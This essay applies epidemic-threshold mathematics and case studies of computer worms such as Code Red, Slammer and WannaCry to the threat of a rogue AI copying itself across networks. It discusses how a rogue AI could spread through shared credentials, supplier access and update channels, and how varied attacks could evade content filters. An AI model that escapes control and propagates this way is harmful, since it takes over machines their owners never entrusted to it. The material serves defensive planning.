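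Random hardening works badly in these networks because, if the threshold is close to zero, defenders have to harden nearly every node to bring an infection below it. Real networks are finite, though, and *Infection dynamics on scale-free networks* (May and Lloyd, 2001) points out that a finite network always has a threshold, because its largest hub has a limited number of contacts. *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) calculates that even with only 10,000 nodes and an exponent of 2.5, this threshold is close to a tenth of that in an evenly connected network with the same average degree.

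Their formulas give the following critical coverage for random hardening when the spreading rate is 0.25 and every node has at least three links:

| Number of nodes | Exponent 3 | Exponent 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71% | 94% |
| 1 million | 81% | 99% |
| 1 billion | 87% | 99.9% |

Evenly connected networks with the same average degrees would need 33% and 56%. The exponent matters more than network size, so "almost everyone" is fair at an exponent of 2.5 but an exaggeration at 3.

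The size of the largest hubs matters just as much. For an internet-like network with an exponent of 2.5 and more than a million nodes, Cohen and colleagues calculated that over 99% of nodes would have to fail at random before the network broke into small, disconnected pieces. Callaway and colleagues used the same exponent but made nodes with much more than 100 links very rare, and the figure dropped to 83%. As thresholds for random immunization, both figures assume an infection that crosses every link it meets. Defenders would need to know how large the biggest hubs are, but a small sample of machines would probably miss them.

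The nodes' degrees alone do not determine the epidemic threshold. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2008), in *Finite epidemic thresholds in fractal scale-free 'large-world' networks*, constructed scale-free networks that keep a threshold at any size. Their hubs tend to link to nodes with few contacts, and paths between distant nodes are long.

### Fixed networks and reinfection

The percolation formula describes the average random network with a given set of degrees, but a defender has one particular network. An adjacency matrix records that network's links in a table with a row and a column for each node, with a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the usual rule for the SIS model, in which the threshold for the spreading rate is one divided by the matrix's largest eigenvalue. This is similar to using the next-generation matrix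 with every node treated as its own type. For a large random network with the degrees in the hub example, the largest eigenvalue is about 59 and the threshold is about 0.017, almost the same as the percolation formula gives.

The rule is less exact when removal is permanent. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié proved in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that if T times the largest eigenvalue is below 1, an outbreak that starts from a few nodes reaches only a vanishing share of a large network. The reverse does not hold. In a ring of machines, each linked to two neighbours, the largest eigenvalue is 2, so the rule puts the threshold at a T of 0.5. Yet even at a T of 0.9, the infection eventually fails to cross a link in each direction and stops after about 19 machines on average. Defenders whose network passes the eigenvalue test can therefore expect small outbreaks, but failing the test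 does not prove that a large one is possible.

*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) claims that the largest eigenvalue determines the threshold in every published model of virus spread, apart from a constant that depends on the model. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2010) tested this for permanent removal on simulated networks of up to ten million nodes with a degree exponent of 4.5. The eigenvalue rule predicted a threshold that fell from 0.11 to 0.06 as the networks grew, while the percolation approach predicted about 0.31 at every size. The simulated thresholds were much closer to the percolation prediction.

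A hub that can be reinfected can infect some of its neighbours, recover, and then catch the infection back from one of them. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras calculated that a hub and its neighbours can sustain an infection by themselves once the spreading rate exceeds one divided by the square root of the hub's number of links. For a management server linked to 10,000 machines, that threshold is 0.01. If the server and the machines each stay infected for a day on average before somebody cleans them, a 1% daily chance of transmission per link reaches the threshold. If cleaning also closes the flaw, the server can catch the infection only once, so this cycle cannot start.

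Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, had already proved that large random networks with any exponent above 3 have no epidemic threshold when nodes can be reinfected. Physicists had generally believed that such networks have a threshold, and *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* had stated that networks with an exponent above 4 behave like evenly connected ones. The proof relies on hubs reinfecting each other. A large hub stays surrounded by infected neighbours for a time that grows exponentially with a power of the network's size, and if the infection dies out there, it can return from another hub because the paths between them are short. Chatterjee and Durrett note that a threshold does exist at these exponents when nodes are permanently removed after infection.

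Even when the threshold is zero, the infected share of machines can be small. Chatterjee and Durrett also proved that at low spreading rates, this share shrinks faster than the square of the rate as the rate falls. The result requires links that stay in place, and Castellano and Pastor-Satorras consider it of limited interest for human diseases because people's contacts change quickly. It may be more relevant to computers, since many links between them last for years.

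### Hardening the hubs first

In the hub example, random hardening has to cover 65% of all nodes. Hardening hubs first is much more efficient. If x is the share of hubs left unhardened, R falls to 1 when

0.05 × (0.95 × 4 × 3 + x × 0.05 × 100 × 99) / 8.8 = 1

which gives x = 0.33. Defenders have to harden two thirds of the hubs, or 3.3% of all nodes. Hardening every ordinary node and no hubs would cover 95% of the network and still leave R at 2.8.

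*Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) compared random and targeted hardening in simulations of the SIS model with a spreading rate of 0.25. In an evenly connected network, both methods needed about 38% coverage to eliminate the infection. In a scale-free network with an exponent of 3, random hardening reduced the infection only slowly, while hardening the best-connected nodes first eliminated it at about 16% coverage. The paper's approximate formula gives 7% for this case, less than half the simulated value, so defenders should be wary of formulas that predict very low coverage.

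They also ran the simulation on a real map of part of the internet with 6,313 nodes and 12,362 links. Hardening a random quarter of the nodes reduced the number infected by less than half, whereas targeted hardening eliminated the infection by protecting a very small fraction of them. They concluded that securing the internet efficiently would require a global organisation to protect a small set of important routers or domains, and admitted that it was hard to see how such an organisation would work.

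Targeted protection can require covering more than a few hubs. Callaway and colleagues found that removing the best-connected 1% of nodes breaks apart a network with an exponent of 2.7, but that 1% includes every node with more than 10 links. Protecting only the most famous servers would therefore miss many of the nodes that need protection.

Targeting also depends on knowing which nodes are hubs. If defenders in the hub example overlook 40% of the hubs, hardening the rest leaves R at 1.19. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, notes that the most effective strategies use the most information about the whole network, so they are hardly feasible when the network is only partly known.

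Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003), in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, found a way to reach hubs without a map of the network, called acquaintance immunisation. Defenders pick nodes at random, choose a random contact of each, and harden that contact. This works because following a link tends to lead to a well-connected node, which is also why infections find hubs. In the hub example, 57% of the contacts chosen would be hubs, although hubs are only 5% of the nodes. By their formula, defenders would have to sample about 10% of the nodes and harden 7.5%.

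| Method in the hub example | Nodes hardened | What defenders need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 65% | Which nodes exist |
| Acquaintance | 7.5% | One contact of each node questioned |
| Hubs first | 3.3% | Which nodes are hubs |

For scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham calculated that acquaintance immunisation lowers the critical coverage from nearly 100% to about 25%, even if the infection crosses every link it meets. Hardening only nodes that at least two others have named lowers the critical coverage further, but requires asking more questions. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) proposed another method based on local information and reported that it was practically as efficient as hardening the best-connected nodes first.

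A regulator could apply the same idea to suppliers by asking a random sample of companies to name one supplier with access to their systems, then starting with the suppliers named more than once. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham expect their method to be harder to manipulate than one in which nodes report their own number of contacts. A supplier that wanted to avoid the cost of hardening could understate its customer list, but it could not easily stop its customers from naming it. Companies might still name the suppliers they remember instead of choosing at random, and so miss those whose access they have forgotten, which is probably the most dangerous kind of access.

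### What is a link between computers?

Draief and colleagues point out that the way a computer worm or virus spreads defines the network it spreads over. A computer therefore has no fixed set of contacts, whereas a person's contacts are roughly the same for influenza and measles. An email virus follows address books, while a worm that scans random addresses can try almost any machine on the open internet. For the scanning worm, every machine with a public address is linked to nearly every other, so all have about the same degree and there are no hubs in the sense used here.

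The internet maps of the early 2000s are a poor guide to how a rogue AI would spread, because they show connections between parts of the network, and a well-connected router carries an attack to its target without being taken over itself. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani acknowledge a similar problem with email viruses, which can travel between nodes that are not neighbours on their map.

For an attacker that can already reach almost any public address, hubs come from shared access. An administrator's password may open thousands of machines. A software supplier may have remote access to hundreds of customers' systems, an update channel can deliver code to every machine that accepts its updates, and one cloud account may control all of a company's servers. The same machine can be a hub in one of these networks and an ordinary node in another, so a model needs a separate degree distribution for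 each way of spreading.

These links often run in one direction. An update server can send code to all its customers, but few of them can send code back. For one-way links, the number that matters is the mean of each node's incoming links times its outgoing links:

R = T × mean(incoming × outgoing) / mean(incoming)

Suppose each hub in the example can reach 100 nodes and each ordinary node can reach 4, but hubs and ordinary nodes both average 8.8 incoming links. R is then only 0.05 × 8.8 = 0.44, because hubs can still infect more nodes but are no more likely than other nodes to be infected. An update server may therefore add little to R if its customers are unlikely to infect it.

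Such a server is still worth hardening, for three reasons. R is an average, and a rare takeover could infect a great many machines in one step. Transmissibility may also be much higher than 0.05 when the receiving machines install whatever the server sends them. Finally, an attacker who chooses targets deliberately would not reach the server with the probability the formula assumes.

To use the threshold formula for shared access, defenders would have to count how many machines each credential, supplier, update channel and cloud account can reach, and how many machines an attacker could use to take it over. A company can get some of these numbers from its own access records, but it can't get them for the whole economy because suppliers usually keep the identities of their other customers confidential.

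Companies can also make hubs smaller. In the original example, with its two-way links, replacing each hub with three separate ones that each handled a third of the contacts would lower R from 2.9 to 0.98. Using ten would lower it to 0.32, without any hardening or loss of links. In practice, this means giving each administrator account access to fewer machines and dividing cloud systems among separate accounts. The gain disappears if the new accounts share a password or if one machine stores the credentials for all of them, because an attacker could then take them over together as if they were still one hub.

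## Uneven spreaders and repeated introductions

An infected hub can cause many new infections because it has many contacts. But two machines with the same number of contacts can also differ greatly in how many others they infect, for instance because a rogue AI finds an administrator's password on one and nothing useful on the other. Epidemiologists call it superspreading when a few cases cause most of the new infections. Superspreading makes any single outbreak more likely to die out by chance, even if R is well above 1, and defenders could mistake this for successful hardening.

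### The dispersion parameter

During the SARS epidemic of 2003, certain patients infected unusually many people. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, pointed out that an average such as R0 can hide this variation. Their model gives each infected member its own expected number of new infections, which follows a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for positive numbers) with mean R. The actual number then varies by chance around that expectation. The result is a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is

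R + R²/k

Here k is the dispersion parameter. If k is very large, every case is expected to cause the same number of new infections, while a small k means a few cases cause most of them. At an R of 2, the variance in new infections per case is 2 when k is very large, 6 when k is 1 and 42 when k is 0.1.

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated a k of 0.16 for SARS. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* (Hartfield and Alizon, 2013) uses 0.65 for a 1966 smallpox outbreak in Birmingham. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (Endo, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) gives an estimate of about 0.1 for the first weeks of COVID-19, which means roughly 10% of cases caused 80% of new infections.

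These values are uncertain. *Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19*, a systematic review, lists 45 estimates of k for COVID-19, ranging from 0.009 to 4.998. *Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models* analyses 16 datasets on seven infections and finds considerable unevenness in all of them, so the unevenness is better established than any particular value of k.

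### Position or the infected member itself

*Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes superspreading in terms of means (high infectiousness) and opportunity (a social setting in which to pass the infection on). For a rogue AI, the means might be a stolen password or a large computing budget, and the opportunity would be a well-connected machine.

Differences in the number of susceptible contacts can produce the same pattern on their own. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, show that if the number of susceptible contacts follows a negative binomial distribution and each contact catches the infection with probability T, the number of new infections also follows a negative binomial distribution, with the same k. So investigators who know only how many others each case infected can't tell why some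 infected so many.

The effect on the threshold depends on why spread is uneven. Uneven numbers of contacts usually raise R, because hubs both catch and spread the infection more often. If infectiousness instead varies at random from one case to the next, R stays the same but outcomes depend more on luck. Defenders can look for hubs in advance, but they cannot know where an attacker will get lucky, so they also need limits on what any single compromised machine can do, such as caps on outgoing connections.

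Infectiousness can also run in families. A copy of a rogue AI that holds a powerful password may give it to every copy it starts. Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel (2025), in *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading*, model this with a correlation δ (delta), the fraction of an infector's departure from the average that its new cases share. If the population average m is below 1, they calculate that an epidemic becomes possible once δ exceeds

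(1 − m) / (1 − m + 1/k)

With m at 0.9 and k at 0.1, a correlation of 1% is enough. The rule that outbreaks die out when R is below 1 still holds, because m is an average over the whole population rather than the members the infection reaches. In 47 reconstructed outbreaks of 13 human infections, the median estimate of δ was 0.126. The sample was not representative, though, and a typical outbreak was also compatible with δ below 0.04.

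### How an outbreak dies by chance

Let q be the probability that an outbreak dies out if it starts from one case. If the first case infects n others, each of them starts its own line of infection, and the outbreak ends only if all n lines end. When the lines are independent, the probability of that is qⁿ. Averaging qⁿ over the negative binomial distribution gives

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

A q of 1 always solves this equation, but when R is above 1 there is also a smaller solution, which is the correct one. You can find it by substituting 0 for q on the right-hand side, then repeatedly substituting the result. With an R of 2 and a k of 0.1, the first result is 0.74, the probability that the first case infects nobody. The second is 0.83, the probability that there is no second generation of infections. The results settle at 0.89, so most outbreaks that die out do so immediately.

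| At R = 2 | Very large k | k = 1 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first case infects nobody | 14% | 33% | 74% |
| Probability that the outbreak dies out (q) | 20% | 50% | 89% |
| Independent starts needed for a 90% chance that at least one takes off | 2 | 4 | 20 |

The formula leaves out some effects, such as the infection reaching more-exposed members first. *Hotspot model shows how location-based superspreading accelerates and reshapes epidemics* compares a similar formula with a detailed simulation and finds that they agree on the probability of extinction. By the time the omitted effects become significant, extinction is already very unlikely.

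The outbreaks that survive grow faster at first. At an R of 2, a first case that infects anyone infects an average of 7.6 people if k is 0.1, and 2.3 if k is very large. Hartfield and Alizon note that the first reported SARS patient in Singapore infected at least 21 people.

Uneven spread also makes outbreaks below the threshold less predictable. At an R of 0.9, the mean outbreak has 10 cases whatever k is, but the standard deviation rises from 30 for a very large k to 95 for a k of 0.1. A large outbreak therefore does not prove that R is above 1.

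### Repeated introductions

An 89% chance that an outbreak dies out is reassuring only if the rogue AI gets a single start. It might get many, because several operators could release agents deliberately, or agents could go rogue separately in different companies. *Sub- or supercritical transmissibilities in a finite disease outbreak* (Waxman and Nouvellet, 2019) gives the probability that an outbreak beginning with n cases dies out as qⁿ, where q is the probability for a single case. The same formula applies to n independent starts by a rogue AI. With an R of 2, a k of 0.1 and 20 starts, the probability that all of them die out is 0.89²⁰, or about 10%, so the chance that at least one takes off is about 90%.

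Preventing half of the starts would lower this chance only to 69%. Reducing R from 2 to 1.2 instead would lower it to 48%, even with all 20 starts, but further starts would raise it again. Protection lasts through repeated starts only if R is below 1.

The same calculation applies to members that are infected at the same time. Hartfield and Alizon estimate that the chance of extinction falls below 0.1% once about 27 people are infected for SARS in Singapore, and 9 for smallpox in Birmingham. With their values of R and k, the formula for q gives about twice as many, 54 and 19. In both calculations, SARS needed about three times as many infected people as smallpox because its spread was more uneven. Early detection gives defenders a better chance of stopping an outbreak while it could still die out by chance, but doctors in Birmingham recognised smallpox only at around the 45th case.

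### Starts that succeed or fail together

Starts are independent if learning how one ends does not change the odds for the others. Different AI models, run by different operators against different networks, are probably close to independent. Twenty copies of one model with the same task are not, because they are likely to try the same methods and meet the same defences. In the extreme case they all succeed or all fail, and the chance that any of them takes off is 11%, compared with 90% for twenty independent starts.

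For a less extreme case, suppose all 20 copies depend on one flaw. Half the time the flaw is open and each start has a 22% chance of taking off. The other half of the time it is closed and no start can succeed. Each start still has an 11% chance overall, but the chance that at least one takes off is about 50%. When that happens, an average of 4.4 outbreaks take off together, compared with 2.4 if the starts are independent. Correlation thus makes a crisis less likely but larger, which is worse overall if responders can handle only a few outbreaks at once.

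Correlated failures are also weaker evidence of safety. If all 20 copies fail in this example, the flaw was almost certainly closed on that occasion, but it may be open next time. To learn about R from failed outbreaks, defenders need to see different models fail under different conditions.

### Why early failures prove little

Waxman and Nouvellet show that every R above 1 has a counterpart below 1 that produces exactly the same sizes and durations among outbreaks that die out:

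lower R = q^(1 + 1/k) × higher R

When k is 0.1, the outbreaks that die out at an R of 2 have the same distribution of sizes and durations as outbreaks at an R of 0.56, with an average of 2.3 cases in both. Investigators therefore can't tell the two values apart by the size or duration of outbreaks that died out. They can only do so by counting what share of all outbreaks died out, because 11% would take off at an R of 2 and none would at 0.56.

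At a k of 0.1, a single failure is therefore only 1.12 times as likely at an R of 0.56 as at an R of 2. Defenders would have to see 26 independent failures in a row before the chance of such a run at an R of 2 dropped below 5%. Ruling out an R of 1.2 by the same standard would take 93. With a very large k, two failures would be enough to rule out an R of 2.

COVID-19 shows how misleading a low early count of local cases can be. By 27 February 2020, the World Health Organization had counted 56 imported cases in the United States and only two known local ones. Kuwait had 43 imported cases and no local ones. Both countries later had large epidemics. Endo and colleagues fitted two models to such counts. The model in which all cases spread the virus equally put R between 0.95 and 1.2, close to the threshold. The model with uneven spread fitted the data much better and put R between 1.4 and 12,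 although the upper limit came mainly from their starting assumptions. Luck was not the only reason for the low counts, because limited testing had surely missed some local cases and quarantine of travellers may have prevented others.

### Estimating R and k

If investigators can trace who infected whom in the first generations, they can estimate R by averaging the number of new infections per case, and k by finding the value that makes the observed numbers most likely. The standard error of the average over n cases is

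√((R + R²/k)/n)

With an R of 2, a k of 0.1 and 20 traced cases, the standard error of the estimated R is 1.4, so the estimate could easily come out at 0.6 or 3.4. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 would take about 670 traced cases, compared with 32 if k were very large.

Investigators also have to follow the latest cases long enough to find any machines they infected. A machine with no known victims may have infected nobody, or its victims may not have been found yet. In *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, estimates of k rise about tenfold when the calculation leaves out the cases at the end of each chain.

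Tracing is not always possible, but the sizes of finished outbreaks also contain information. As *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease* explains, an outbreak from one start ends at exactly c cases with a probability of 1/c times the probability that c cases together infect c − 1 others. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, use such probabilities to estimate both parameters. Their best estimate of R is simple:

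R = 1 − 1/(mean outbreak size)

Data on 125 clusters of monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984 gave an estimated R of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.21–0.42) and an estimated k of 0.36, with a much wider interval of 0.14–2.57. Contact tracing of the same cases gave the same R and narrowed the interval for k to 0.17–0.75.

This method cannot show that R is below 1, because it assumes this and its formula never gives a value above 1. If R were 2 and k were 0.1, defenders who applied the method to the outbreaks that died out would estimate R at 0.56 and wrongly conclude that they were safe.

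Incomplete records also distort the estimate. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith find that the estimate of R is too low when investigators miss cases at random. It is too high when they overlook small outbreaks but examine large ones thoroughly, or when they treat several independent introductions as one outbreak. That last mistake would be easy to make with the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack. The estimates are fairly reliable when investigators see at least 80% of cases, but companies would probably detect or report far fewer.

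Growing outbreaks need other methods. *Estimating Re and overdispersion in secondary cases* (Hodcroft, Wohlfender and colleagues, 2025) groups COVID-19 cases by identical virus genomes, which splits a long chain of infections into short ones wherever the virus mutated. In simulations, the method gave reliable values of R up to about 1.4, but it could not reliably estimate the share of cases that testing had found. *A Bayesian modelling framework with model comparison for epidemics with super-spreading* uses case counts over time from single outbreaks in New Zealand. For a 2020 outbreak in Southland, it estimates an R of 2.26, with an interval of 1.17 to 3.37. The whole interval is above 1, so one growing outbreak can be enough to show that R exceeds 1, whereas showing that R is below 1 may take more than dozens of failed outbreaks.

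Defenders can also use estimates of R and k to decide when an outbreak is large enough to cause concern. With the monkeypox values, there was a 95% chance that the largest of 100 outbreaks would stay below 17 cases. Assuming more even spread lowered that limit to 10, which would have caused false alarms.

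## What computer worms showed about patching and quarantine

Computers have had epidemics since the 1980s, and researchers measured some of them closely enough to calculate R. Early viruses spread when people shared infected disks or files, but worms spread from machine to machine without human help, which makes them a closer parallel to a rogue AI.

### Viruses on floppy disks

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemic thresholds to computer viruses in 1991. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reviews their models, which are versions of the SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) model. They include a daily probability that an infected machine infects another and a daily probability that its owner finds and removes the virus.

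The IBM group collected virus reports from a fixed set of large companies with several hundred thousand PCs. They counted everything that followed from one virus entering a company as a single incident. *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (Kephart and White, 1992) reports that the average incident infected 3.4 PCs while the companies were still introducing anti-virus software, user training and central reporting. By 1991, with these measures in place, the average was 1.6. These averages imply that R fell from about 0.71 to 0.38, using the formula R = 1 − 1/(mean outbreak size). Both values are probably too low, because the averages include incidents in which somebody detected the virus before it infected any PC.

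That formula cannot show that R is below 1, but Kephart and White had other evidence that it was. Very large incidents had always been rare in these companies. Incidents with uncommon viruses also did not cluster in time or place, though they would have if the viruses had been spreading between parts of a company. Many of the same viruses were holding steady or becoming more common in the wider world, so they must have been above the threshold there. A company can therefore stay below the threshold while the world around it is above it. Such a company still has incidents, which White and colleagues put at about one per quarter for every 1,000 PCs.

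Only 15% to 20% of the viruses in IBM's collection had turned up in real incidents, and Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many of them being below the epidemic threshold. Those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, which the paper explains by people swapping software mainly with others nearby. Well-protected companies had few infected machines, and the paper suggests this was because staff checked the neighbouring machines whenever somebody found an infected one. This contact tracing removes viruses sooner from the machines most likely to be infected.

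The largest changes in virus prevalence had little to do with anti-virus software. The Jerusalem virus was among the most common in 1990, but the IBM group saw it only once in the first half of 1995. White and colleagues attribute its decline to the spread of Windows, which often would not start on a machine carrying a virus of this type. This unplanned effect sped up removal everywhere, because owners had to get rid of the virus before they could go back to work.

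### R for a worm that probes random addresses

A scanning worm tries internet addresses at random. The older and still common type of address, IPv4, allows 2^32 of them, or about 4.3 billion. If N hosts have the flaw that the worm exploits, each probe reaches one of them with probability N/2^32. An infected host that sends r probes per second for a time T therefore infects

R = r × N × T / 2^32

others at the start of an outbreak.

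*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) models Code Red, a 2001 worm, with 360,000 vulnerable hosts and 10 probes a second from each infected host. One address in about 11,900 belongs to a vulnerable host, so an infected host finds one every 20 minutes, or 72 a day. If owners clean infected hosts after a day, R is about 72.

Patching alone would have to reach 1 − 1/72, or 98.6% of the vulnerable hosts. Without any patching, removal would have to come within about 20 minutes of infection. Defenders can also combine the two:

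| Time until removal | R without patching | Critical coverage | Hosts that can stay vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.0 | 67% | 119,000 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 92% | 30,000 |
| 1 day | 72 | 98.6% | 5,000 |
| 1 week | 507 | 99.8% | 710 |

The last column is 2^32/(r × T), which does not depend on how many hosts originally had the flaw. It is another form of Kermack and McKendrick's threshold density. If 3.6 million hosts had the same flaw, defenders could still leave only about 5,000 of them unpatched, so the critical coverage would rise to 99.86%.

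These figures assume that patches always work. If the patch failed on 2% of hosts, R would still be 1.4 after every owner had tried to install it.

The formula also assumes that the worm is equally likely to probe every address. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, sent three eighths of its probes to the block of 65,536 addresses around the infected host. In a block with 100 vulnerable hosts, those probes alone would find victims almost seven times as fast as random probing of the whole internet. A company with many unpatched machines in one block can therefore be far above the threshold even if the internet as a whole is below it. On newer IPv6 networks, random probes would almost never hit anything because there are 2^128 possible addresses, so a worm would have to find addresses some other way.

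### Code Red

Microsoft released the patch for the flaw that Code Red exploited on 26 June 2001, eight days after a security company had made the flaw public. The worm's first version appeared on 12 July and did little damage, because every copy tried the same addresses in the same order and mostly reached machines that other copies had already tried. On 19 July a slightly changed version appeared in which each copy tried different addresses. Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002) found in *Code-Red* that this version infected more than 359,000 machines worldwide in less than 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 a minute.

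Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted an epidemic curve to the number of probes arriving at one site. They estimated that each infected host found about 1.8 others an hour at first, compared with 3 in the illustration above. Moore, Shannon and claffy observed about 11 probes a second, but *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* gives about 6, which would fit the lower estimate. If infected hosts are removed after a day, 1.8 an hour gives an R of 43 and a critical coverage of 97.7%. The lower rate therefore hardly changes the share of hosts that must be patched, but it extends the deadline for removal from 20 minutes to 33.

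Code Red was designed to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July, but some hosts with the wrong date kept it alive until 1 August, when it became active everywhere again. Staniford and colleagues estimated that each infected host was then infecting 0.7 others an hour, which suggests that the number of vulnerable hosts had fallen by about 60%. Even if each infected host had been removed after a day, R would still have been about 17. The worm spread to roughly 275,000 addresses by midnight that day.

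A direct survey found less patching than this. From late July, Moore, Shannon and claffy tested 10,000 of the originally infected hosts each day. The patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage and a predicted second outbreak. It was 32% when the worm returned and rose to 64% only afterward. Owners may have disconnected or blocked some hosts without patching them, which would explain part of the gap between the two estimates.

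Restarting an infected machine removed Code Red but left the flaw unpatched. On 19 July, so many hosts were sending probes that some machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

### Slammer

Slammer began to spread on 25 January 2003, about six months after Microsoft released a patch. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within 10 minutes and at least 75,000 hosts in all. Each infected host sent about 4,000 probes a second on average in the early phase.

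With these numbers, the formula predicts one new infection per host every 14 seconds and a doubling time of about 10 seconds. CAIDA, an internet measurement group, reports a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one, for the first minute. The two figures agree well, given that 75,000 is only a lower bound for the number of vulnerable hosts. Growth then slowed because the worm's traffic clogged the networks.

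If each host had kept up that rate until somebody cleaned it a day later, R would have been about 6,000, and stopping the spread by patching would have meant leaving no more than a dozen hosts on the internet unpatched. Without patching, infected hosts would have had to be cleaned or disconnected within 14 seconds. Many sites blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, which Moore, Paxson and colleagues regard as a quick response, but the worm had already infected almost every host it could, so the filters relieved the networks but did not limit the number of infections.

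### Conficker and WannaCry

The Conficker worm shows how long removal can take. It began to spread in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, and infected millions of Windows machines. Defenders took control of the domains its operators needed to send commands, and the operators abandoned it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. They also found that national centres that helped owners clean their machines had no visible effect on how quickly infections declined.

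Cutting off the operators made Conficker much less dangerous, but it did not clean the infected machines. If a worm sent 10 probes a second and stayed on each machine for an average of one year, only about 14 hosts could safely stay vulnerable.

Microsoft released the patch for the flaw behind WannaCry on 14 March 2017. The worm started to spread 59 days later, on 12 May, and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The first wave stopped by luck, when the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered an internet domain that each copy tried to contact before going further. Once the domain answered, new copies shut down. In the formula, T fell to almost zero for every new infection at once, while N stayed the same. The measure failed on machines that could not reach the domain, and defenders cannot rely on the next attacker to include such a switch.

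### How fast and how complete a quarantine must be

The companies Kephart and White studied could rely on people to keep viruses below the epidemic threshold because disks changed hands slowly. Moore, Shannon and colleagues point out that worms spread many orders of magnitude faster, while people still clean and patch computers at roughly the same speed as before. In *Internet Quarantine*, they therefore asked what an automatic system for blocking a worm's traffic would have to do to contain it.

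They simulated an outbreak with the Code Red values given above and counted a quarantine as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable hosts after 24 hours. They chose 24 hours because specialists would need at least a day to develop and distribute a cure. Luck in the first few probes makes a large difference. After four hours without defence, the worm had infected 55% of hosts in the average run but 80% in the 95th percentile. They used the 95th percentile throughout because a system built for the average run would often fail.

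The simulation compared two ways of blocking. With blacklisting, every host ignores traffic from a list of infected addresses, and each newly infected machine has to be added to the list. This worked if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. The formula for R gives the same limit, because blacklisting removes each infected machine a fixed time after its infection. With slower reactions, the worm would eventually have reached every vulnerable host.

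Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains the worm's characteristic code, so one detection is enough to stop all copies. It worked with a reaction time of up to two hours. This deadline depends on how far the worm spreads before the filter switches on. At three new infections per host per hour, one infected host becomes about 400 in two hours on average, or about 0.1% of the vulnerable population. One detection is no longer enough if the copies do not resemble each other. In the extreme case, where every infected host needs its own signature, filtering works no better than blacklisting. A worm that devised its own attacks might come close to that case.

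Faster worms leave less time to respond. When a worm sent 100 probes a second, blacklisting had to react within 3 minutes, and filtering within 18 minutes, to keep infections to 10% of hosts. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes.

All these results assume that every host takes part. For a more realistic test, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used a map of 11,582 networks that made up the internet on the day of the Code Red outbreak, and placed filters either at the edge of randomly chosen customer networks or inside the best-connected internet providers. With Code Red's speed and a reaction time of two hours, the results were:

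| Where the filters are | Paths between vulnerable hosts covered | Hosts infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of customer networks | 75% | More than 25% |
| 20 largest providers | 95% | A minority |
| 40 largest providers | 98% | Less than 5% |

Filtering at forty providers did far more to contain worms than filtering at thousands of customer networks, because most traffic passes through those providers on its way to somewhere else. Internet maps are therefore useful for deciding where to put filters, even though they are a poor guide to which machines a worm will infect.

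Filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18% against a worm that sent 100 probes a second, however quickly the filters reacted. They covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable hosts. Without filters, an infected host would have found 28 others an hour, so the remaining 1.1% of paths still allowed about one new infection every three hours. At that rate, one infection could grow to more than a thousand in a day. If each host were cleaned a day after infection, R would still be about 7.5. With the filters in place, defenders could bring R below 1 by cleaning hosts within three hours, which is hard but far easier than cleaning them within two minutes, as they would have to without filters.

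Moore, Shannon and colleagues discuss another option, limiting how often each machine may connect to machines it has not contacted before. This could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten without much harm to normal use. A tenfold slowdown would reduce an R of 72 to about 7 and the critical coverage from 98.6% to 86%. The limit would have to apply almost everywhere, because each machine without it would spread the worm at full speed.

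A year later, *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) described methods for network hardware that stop a scanning host after fewer than 10 probes, with few false alarms. The time until removal then no longer matters, and R is the number of probes multiplied by the share of addresses that are vulnerable. Ten probes would give Code Red an R of less than 0.001 on the open internet, but an R of 1 inside a company network where one address in ten is vulnerable.

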